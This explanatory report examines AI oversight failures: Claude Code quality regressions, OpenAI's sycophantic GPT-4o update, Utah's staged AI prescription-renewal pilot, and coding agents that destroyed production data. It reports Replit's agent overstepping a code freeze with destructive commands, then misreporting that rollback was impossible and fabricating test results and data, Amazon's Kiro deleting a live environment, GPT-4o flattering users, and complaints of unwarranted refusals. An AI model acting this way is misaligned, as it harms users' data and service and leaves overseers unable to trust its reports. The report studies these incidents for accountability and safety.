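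| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | Change was deliberate | 7 April, after 34 days |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March | No separate date published | More than a week | 10 April, after 15 days |
| Limits on length of text | 16 April | No separate date published | By 20 April | 20 April, after 4 days |

### Why the tests missed the decline

Most of the faults affected only part of the traffic, which makes them almost invisible in an average. Suppose that an agent completes 80% of its tasks, and that on the wrong server it completes only 60%. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly this many independent runs of each version:

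n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall of 0.16 points, n is about a million. With 16% of requests on the wrong servers, as in the worst hour, n is about 2,600. A team that compared the two types of server directly would need only about 80 runs on each, because it would be measuring the full gap of 20 points. But the team would first have to think of splitting the results by server type, and in August 2025 nobody at Anthropic immediately connected the spike in complaints with that day's traffic change.

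The formula also shows why Anthropic blamed itself for relying on noisy evaluations. If the length limits lowered a score from 80% to 77%, a test of 500 runs per version would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise, but a test set can still lack the tasks that a change affects.

Easy tasks hide changes in effort in the same way. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one model at low, medium and high effort on two small tasks: a piece of code with eight planted faults and a set of ten maths and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks. Saxton found a difference only in time, and notes that neither task needed more thinking than the model did at low effort. A developer with a large codebase may see a much bigger difference. According to Anthropic's guide *Choosing a Claude model and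 effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), the setting also controls how many files the agent reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user.

Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the server problems partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If the agent writes a line with a syntax error, sees the error message and corrects it, a test that grades only the final code records a success, even though the user waits longer and pays for the extra work. Anthropic's own guide to evaluations advises grading results more than the steps taken to reach them, which can make this kind of decline harder to detect.

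The faults were harder to separate because they overlapped. All three server faults were active in the last days of August 2025, and they caused different symptoms on different models and platforms. In 2026 the lower effort and the deletion bug overlapped for 12 days, and the bug remained for another three days after high effort was restored on 7 April. A user who tried again on 8 April and still got poor work could reasonably have concluded that the lower effort had not contributed to the problem.

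Many of Anthropic's staff were also using a different version of Claude Code from their customers, one built for testing new features. An internal-only experiment with how the software queues messages made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Testers could trigger the bug only by leaving a session alone for an hour and then continuing to work in it.

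Finally, Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 this kept engineers from examining the sessions they needed to reproduce the bugs. Aggregate statistics could fill some of the gap without anyone having to read individual conversations. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions with a method designed to preserve privacy. That study was about how people use the tool, but similar statistics on the agent's behavior, such as how many files it reads before its first edit, might show a change within days.

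### Complaints as an alarm

In both episodes, users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic credits the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with allowing it to find and fix the 2026 problems. In its status notice of 9 September 2025, part of *Model output quality* (2025), it also thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

Complaints reveal faults slowly, however. They began in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not tell them from the normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. In 2026 it started looking into reports in early March and reversed the first change five weeks after making it. A fault that makes requests fail outright is much easier to recognise. Anthropic posted *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice about such errors, at 10:34 UTC on 27 November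 and reported a fix six minutes later.

Providers also have reason to doubt complaints about quality. Willison remarked in 2025 that such complaints are often unfounded. Users may be giving the agent harder work, or may have stopped being impressed by it. But in April 2026, Willison concluded that the latest complaints were grounded in real problems (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026).

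The most detailed complaint was an analysis of Claude Code's behaviour on the software site GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), the analysis found that from late February into early March the agent went from reading several files before an edit to editing first. Laurenzo linked this to a reduction in the model's reasoning.

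Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed part of the analysis in early April in a reply he also posted to the forum Hacker News. He wrote that Anthropic had recently stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so saved transcripts could make the model seem to have thought less than it had. He said medium effort was a good balance for most users and that a dialog had told them about the change. One developer in the same discussion still didn't notice the change until quality "nosedived", and lost about a day's work.

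Cherny may have been right about the missing reasoning, but the change in how the agent edited files did not depend on whether its reasoning was visible. A lower default effort setting could not explain every complaint either. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, told followers that the agent was sloppy and repeated mistakes even though he had set effort to the maximum. When a user later submitted five session transcripts, Cherny found that effort had been high throughout. He pointed to a feature that lets the model adjust how much it reasons, which had given some turns no reasoning. The April postmortem does not list this feature among its three causes, so the postmortem may not account for everything that users noticed.

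Outside measurements were no more decisive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security firm, found vulnerabilities in 52% of the tasks it gave Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. But Veracode was comparing models, so its figures would not reveal a bug that appears in one product only after an hour's pause.

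### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI had a similar failure a year earlier with GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

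OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before release. The offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but most of their concern was about tone and style. Nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to check, and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the model.

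The user trial was a weak check on this fault because users often like agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, and believes these helped make the model more agreeable. A trial that also measures what users like will tend to favour the results of that training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

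OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, also supported the testers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that it has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had no test that enforced that section.

### Who could have stopped the releases

All six of Anthropic's changes and OpenAI's update were the provider's decisions. Both companies write "we" throughout and do not name a person or team with the power to refuse a change. OpenAI does explain that a failed safety evaluation could block a launch, but these evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. Expert testers could object to a model's behaviour but could not block its launch. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.

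Modest evidence would have been enough to reveal the problems with several of Anthropic's changes. An automatic search for stray Thai or Chinese characters could have caught the TPU fault, and the company has since added one. A test that left a session idle for an hour, took several more turns and counted the remaining blocks of reasoning would have exposed the deletion bug. The company ran wider evaluations of the length limits within days of release, so those evaluations either already existed or were easy to assemble.

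The effort default is different, because further testing might have confirmed what Anthropic already knew. Only users could show how much quality they would give up for speed. The company could have offered medium effort to some of them first and looked at how those with long, difficult tasks responded.

Deployers had little control over any of this. A Claude Code user could raise the effort setting, but Nolan reports that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could not. Raising effort also did not restore the deleted reasoning. Maier (2026) complains more broadly in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that a seller can adjust a hosted model's quality with a control the buyer cannot read.

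That lack of visibility encouraged suspicion that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, and the faults it documented are enough to explain much of the decline. But it did knowingly choose a default that performed slightly worse in order to increase speed and reduce usage. Users who could see only the results couldn't tell a bug from a decision to save computing power. They also waited a long time for an explanation. Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change.

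### Whether the remedies worked

After the server faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, continuous quality checks on its live systems, and tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. Six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. This time the faults were in Claude Code's own software, and Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers and the API were unaffected. The live checks may have helped, although the company does not say so.

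In April 2026, Anthropic promised changes to how it tests and releases Claude Code. More employees would use the exact public version. Anthropic would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and engineers would test the effect of each line. Any change that might reduce intelligence in exchange for another benefit would have a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic had already used canary groups in 2025, and they had not been enough. A gradual rollout helps only if someone compares the early users with the rest and can halt the expansion, and Anthropic did not publish thresholds for halting it.

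Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and they gave no figure for false alarms. Opus 4.7 was also released three weeks after the bug shipped.

Outsiders can see some later changes. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* announced a default of "xhigh" effort, one level above high, for users who had not chosen a level. By the autumn, Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page for developers, listed medium as the default for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The lower default doesn't show that the company repeated its mistake, because medium effort on a newer model may produce better work than high effort on an older one, and Claude Code can have a different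 default from the API.

Maier also describes continued complaints, about unwarranted refusals by Opus 4.7 and about Opus 5 rewriting large parts of a codebase to fix a small bug. These may be traits of new models rather than regressions that tests missed, and counting complaints cannot distinguish the two. A better measure would be the time from a harmful change to its reversal, which ranged from four to 34 days in the two postmortems. Anthropic reversed the length limits fastest, having released them while it was already investigating the other complaints.

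## A prescription-renewal agent released in stages in Utah

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how quickly to release a change and when to withdraw it. Utah, by contrast, has made staged release a condition of an agent's permission to operate. The agent, from the health technology company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for patients who have run out of refills. Doctronic builds the agent and runs the service, so it is both provider and deployer.

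State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed a 12-month contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. The signed contract is public under its original title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In an attached proposal, Doctronic argued that doctors often renew long-term medicines without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

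### From the request to the pharmacy

A patient creates an account on Doctronic's website, learns that they are dealing with an AI, and proves their identity through an outside verification service. They then upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. It also searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. At launch the company charged $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

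The drug must be on an approved list, which had 192 entries when the parties signed. Most treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the list also includes contraceptives and blood thinners. It has no controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. The list includes ibuprofen and celecoxib, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot excludes pain drugs. The office has since removed two entries, a headache medicine containing butalbital and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, which leaves 190.

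Next, the agent asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and if it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in health and any laboratory tests that are due. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

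The contract also requires the agent to hand over a case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets only a technical support address.

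Some of these rules are vague. Under the contract, the agent must hand over when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the text does not define. Utah's second renewal pilot, with the psychiatric company Legion Health, has more specific rules. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, that agent must hand over if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These rules are easier to test because a tester can, for example, mention a pregnancy and check whether the agent hands over.

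The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants companies to treat a handover as correct behaviour. The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Doctronic may still have a financial reason to escalate less, since patients the agent doesn't clear can get a free video visit, which takes up a doctor's time.

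### The company's comparison with doctors

Doctronic's main evidence before release was a comparison of its AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone, rather than on prescription renewals. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they judged the AI's better in 36.1% of them. Doctronic's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study.

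These figures measure agreement with a clinician, who may also be wrong, and do not show whether the patients recovered. In urgent care, a doctor has to work out what is causing a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether a familiar drug still suits the patient and whether any tests are overdue. Even so, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a page for patients, cites the 99.2% figure in support of the refill service. The company also reported no hallucinations (invented clinical information) in the 500 cases, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

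### Three stages of review

The signed contract reduces the doctors' role in three steps:

| Stage | Cases covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

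News reports at launch described the first stage as 250 renewals in each drug class, not 250 patients in total, and the office later changed the contract to match. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in the second stage, far less than the contract requires.

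The change to separate groups makes the test much stronger for less common drugs. The original list sorts its 192 entries into nine classes, and only five are blood thinners or similar drugs. If patients had requested every drug equally often, 250 renewals would have included six or seven for these drugs. Seven renewals without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 35%, in a class where mistakes can cause serious bleeding or a stroke. But a group can still contain very different drugs. Flecainide was in the same class as common cholesterol and blood pressure medicines, so the group could have reached 250 prescriptions with few or none for flecainide.

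### What 250 clean cases can show

If doctors found no wrong renewals among 250, the upper limit on the error rate under the 3/n rule would be 3/250, or 1.2%. If they also found none in the next 1,000, the limit would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%.

Such a review can reveal common mistakes visible in the record, such as a misread label, a missed interaction between two listed drugs or an overdue blood test. It is much weaker when the record is incomplete. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the agent and the reviewing doctor may both approve a drug that harms the patient.

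The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to patients' existing health records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the benefits of that access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed better record access among the improvements to the pilot.

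Some harms also appear too late or too rarely for the doctors' reviews to catch. A patient may stay on an outdated drug for years, and a doctor who reviews the renewal the day it is made will not see the result. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not occur in 250 cases, or even in 1,250.

The third stage may take a long time to reveal a moderately rare fault. If the agent handled 1,000 renewals a month and got two wrong, doctors reviewing 5–10% of renewals could expect to see one of these errors about every five to ten months. The company also plans regular updates, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Each change weakens the earlier evidence, but the contract does not require the count of 250 to start again.

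### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. Out of every 100 requests, the agent recommended about 72 for renewal and passed 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations, or about 66 of the 72, and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought the agent was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on, or about nine of the 28. The office calls this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

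A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and in most cases thought the extra information was unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise this figure, because it covered only renewals the first doctor had questioned. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the renewals the first doctor had approved to a second doctor.

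The choice between 91% and 97% could decide whether the agent advances. Utah also has pilots in which an AI diagnoses and treats certain conditions, such as mild acne. The office says these pilots must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no mandatory handovers before they leave the first stage. Doctronic would meet the 95% threshold only with the higher figure. Its own signed contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but gives no passing score.

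The sample was small, and Fierce Healthcare reports only percentages. With 250 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval around 91% would run from about 87% to 94%. The rate of questioned renewals suggests that the doctors were reading the cases and not approving everything. The office has started an independent review of the data.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Under the contract, a patient can still sue if the agent renews a drug that has become unsafe for them and they end up in hospital. Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and must cover any claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from its work in the pilot. Oskowitz has publicly accepted this role, telling IT Brief UK, "We will take the risk," whether or not the AI caused the problem.

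Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. The office says this makes a practitioner accountable for every order and leaves the licensing standards for doctors unchanged. But in the signed contract, the division agreed not to enforce rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. That doctor could still face a malpractice claim. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a doctor who reviews and approves a case in the first stage.

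Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. The office says participants must have such insurance or set aside their own money for claims, although the October 2025 contract mentions only adequate "financial resources". Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but it does not determine who was at fault. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled such questions, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to. She considers most of the drugs in the pilot low risk.

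A patient who wanted to prove that the agent made a mistake would need the trace of its decisions. Doctronic promised to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review. But the contract exempts Doctronic's AI from a telehealth rule that would require it to create medical records for patients and make them available.

### Reporting and stopping

Each month, Doctronic must tell the office how many requests the agent accepted and denied, how many of each the doctors reviewed, and how often the doctors agreed with the agent. The reports also cover complaints and include a random sample of cases without patients' names. If the company learns that a renewal caused harm, it must report it, but the contract sets no deadline. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes a separate channel for reporting such events between the regular reports.

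The company may never learn of some harms. A patient with a bad reaction may go to a hospital with no connection to Doctronic, where doctors may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. The office could look for these cases by contacting a sample of patients a few weeks after their renewals.

The office can change the terms or end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If it ends the pilot, the waiver stops and the division can enforce the ordinary rules again. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and can cancel the contract if the plan is inadequate.

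Doctronic's contract has no automatic stop, so someone at the office or the company has to decide to stop the pilot. In the pilots where an AI diagnoses patients, a severe adverse event triggers an immediate pause, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. Companies must also report the event within 24 hours.

Patients could still have up to 90 days of medicine after the agent was stopped, so someone would have to find the affected patients and warn them. According to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page about the pilot, company doctors will follow up with individual patients "as needed".

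### Objections from doctors and outside testers

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, objected within days of the announcement. He told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

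The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. The doctor's approval is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about the later stages, when a prescription can reach the pharmacy before any doctor sees it. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

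In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, so Utah's conditions are for now the main specific control on the agent.

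An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that firm limits prevent the agent from supplying controlled substances. This is reassuring about ordinary patients and the drugs people are most likely to seek by deception, but less so about someone who lies to get another drug on the list, such as a blood thinner their doctor has told them to stop taking.

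Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which officials approve a narrow use of AI and soon accept much wider ones. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she says the pilot has meaningful safeguards. She is now a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". But doctors were still reviewing every refill six months after launch, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 6 July 2026). The company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

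Utah has meanwhile approved more companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 9 October that the pilots included Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Doctronic's original 12-month term ended later that month. In its published answers, the office says it must decide on any continuation but does not report a decision.

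About three months after launch, the office said neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic gave the office its own analyses of the cases where doctors and the agent disagreed, and none ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. A doctor approved every renewal, so this record reflects the agent and the doctor together. The published results contain no data on how patients fared after a renewal, such as side effects, hospital visits or whether they kept taking their medicine. The office has said it lacks robust evidence of benefits because it scheduled most measurements of benefits for the later stages.

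## Coding agents that damaged production systems

In the first stage of Utah's pilot, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Coding agents often work without such a check, and many can run any command their user can, including ones that delete data. Software teams traditionally limit the damage from mistakes by keeping several copies of a system. They write changes in a development environment, test them in a staging environment that resembles the real one, and then apply them in production, the live system that customers use. Between July 2025 and July 2026, several agents deleted production data or their users' files, which led to disputes about who had made the mistake.

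### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent. It also hosts the finished software and its data, so one company supplied the agent, the database and the means of restoring it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was a customer in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) describes SaaStr as running an online community and events for people starting software businesses. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, Lemkin had spent nine days directing the agent as it built a front end for a database of business contacts.

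Lemkin then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. When he came back to the project, the agent had erased the database. He made the deletion public on 18 July.

Lemkin's instructions were clear. Besides the freeze, he had given the agent a standing order to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). Large companies usually enforce a freeze through the release system, which rejects changes until someone lifts the freeze. Lemkin's freeze seems to have existed only as text in a conversation. The agent could still write to the live database, so the data was protected only as long as the model followed his instructions.

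### What the agent wrote and what the records showed

Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had "panicked", disregarded his instructions and committed a "catastrophic failure of judgment". It also wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, as Lemkin announced in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, but describes the recovery as manual.

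The agent was right that it had broken its instructions, since the conversation contained them and the database was gone. It was wrong about the rollback, because Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback also reverses database changes. No record could confirm that it "panicked". People often mention panic when they explain this kind of mistake, so a model trained on human writing may give the same explanation whatever caused the command. Experiments are needed to find out how reliable such explanations are.

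The false claim about recovery could have made the loss permanent. A Replit rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, so if Lemkin had believed the agent and started rebuilding, each day of new work would have added to what a rollback erased. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page records that the claim did delay recovery. The page also lists fabricated test results and fake data, so the agent misled its user about more than the rollback. Vanlightly, a software engineer, considers it lucky that Lemkin went against the agent's advice.

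### Replit's changes

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable, wrote that it "should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund. Over the following weekend, Replit began automatically separating development and production databases so that an agent working on new code could not delete live data. It also worked on staging environments, improved its rollback system and developed a "planning-only" mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

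None of these changes depends on the model following instructions more reliably. Separating the development and production databases would have protected Lemkin's data even if the agent had ignored every instruction, and the planning mode provides a technical way to enforce a freeze, which was missing before. But some finished changes still have to alter the live database. A script that harmlessly removes a column from a development copy with invented customers will destroy real records when it runs on the live system. A team still needs someone to review such scripts, and a recent backup in case the reviewer misses something.

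### Amazon's Kiro and the December disruption

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use the company's own coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had played a part in an AWS disruption in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of their account, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used.

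Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a common way to fix a fault in development, where nobody depends on it. In production, customers have no service until the new environment works. The agent may therefore have used a method in production that would have been reasonable in development.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the interruption brief and gave no duration, but both accounts may be accurate, since a spending tool can be unavailable for 13 hours without many people noticing.

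The Financial Times and Amazon differ more sharply over a second event. The newspaper reported at least two outages that involved Amazon's AI tools. In the article, reproduced as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second mistake happened but interrupted no AWS service. Outsiders can't check this because, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon never released its internal report on the December incident.

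### Testing the phrase "user error"

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role, the set of permissions AWS gives to a person or program, could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a Briefly news digest, reports that Kiro had the permissions of the engineer operating it and that an error had made these broader than expected. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, so the access setting was a cause.

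The outage required both the engineer's overly broad permissions and the agent's choice, and "user error" describes only the first. An engineer can hold such permissions for years without causing harm, as long as no person or agent uses them badly. If Kiro had repaired the environment in place, the service would probably have stayed up.

The "user" may also have been two people, the engineer who started Kiro and the person who configured the role. Both presumably worked for Amazon, which had also built the agent. A customer who could not open Cost Explorer would therefore have had the same company to complain to, whether the fault lay with the engineer, the person who configured the role, or the agent.

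| | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Freeze the code, and show every change before making it | Carry out certain changes |
| Permission granted | The agent could delete live data while doing development work | A role broader than expected, which Kiro shared with its operator |
| Agent's choice | Destructive commands during the freeze | Deleting and recreating the environment |
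| Missing safeguard | Separate development and live databases | Compulsory peer review for production access |
| Reviewer | Lemkin found the deletion when he returned | Two people normally sign off, but the wider access apparently let Kiro proceed |

"User error" hardly fits the Replit case, because Lemkin's instructions forbade what the agent did and Replit's design gave it access to live data. The phrase fits the Amazon case better. According to Briefly, Amazon said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". An authorisation prompt requires the operator's approval, whereas a role limits what the system will accept. The public accounts do not establish whether the engineer approved the deletion, someone had switched the prompts off, or Kiro failed to request authorisation when it should have, which matters because the first would be an operator's mistake and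 the last would be a fault in the product.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Two incidents are too few to show whether they are, because a count of two is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 incidents over the same period. To compare agents with people, the company would also need to know how many changes each had made and how risky they were.

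Amazon's own history offers better support for its position. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took many companies' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT, and did far more damage than the December incident. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, so ordinary automation can also fail badly. But Amazon blamed a person for the December incident. Engineers can point to a faulty line in a conventional program, but there may be no such line when an agent makes a bad decision, which makes the access setting the easiest fault to name.

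### Peer review and senior sign-off

After the December incident, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. A colleague must now review access before an engineer, or any agent using that engineer's permissions, can reach the live system. This addresses the problem of broad permissions, but it does not by itself require a second person to check each command the agent runs.

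In March 2026 the Financial Times reported a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site. An internal briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors, and the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, an approval rule limited to AI-assisted changes would not have applied to most of the outages.

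Senior approval works best when a change is written down before it runs, because an experienced engineer who reads the script may know that dozens of other services depend on the table it alters. But the agent seems to have chosen the December deletion while already at work, so a reviewer who had approved "certain changes" beforehand would not have seen it.

Reviewers' time is also limited. A senior engineer who reviews ten changes a day for 15 minutes each spends two and a half hours on review. If agents triple the number of changes, reviewing each one as carefully takes seven and a half hours, and approval fatigue is likely to set in, as it did among Anthropic's testers. Senior engineers may do better reviewing a few well-described plans, but then the software has to stop the agent from departing from an approved plan.

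A signature also gives the organisation someone to blame. If the senior engineer approves 30 changes in a day and one brings down the shop, the record will show that a qualified person accepted the risk, but perhaps not how little time that person had to review each one.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure despite having little control over the system, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

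One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on misleading information from equipment that others had designed. The supervisor of a coding agent can be in a similar position. If the agent reports that it has cleaned up some temporary files, the supervisor has to check to learn what it deleted.

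The idea does not excuse every operator. Some users do have control, and they would have less reason to take care if nobody could ever blame them. It is fair to blame an operator who knew or should have known what the agent could do and had a practical way to prevent the harm but did not use it. An example is a developer who, to save time, switches off a working sandbox on the only machine that holds a client's records. It would be unfair to blame an engineer for using an approved tool with a role that someone else set up, unless there was some warning that the role was too broad.

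A company meets this standard more easily than an individual. Amazon could set the role, require a second approval and change the agent, so it is fair to hold Amazon responsible for the December disruption under either version of events. Whether it is fair to blame the engineer depends on facts Amazon has not made public.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

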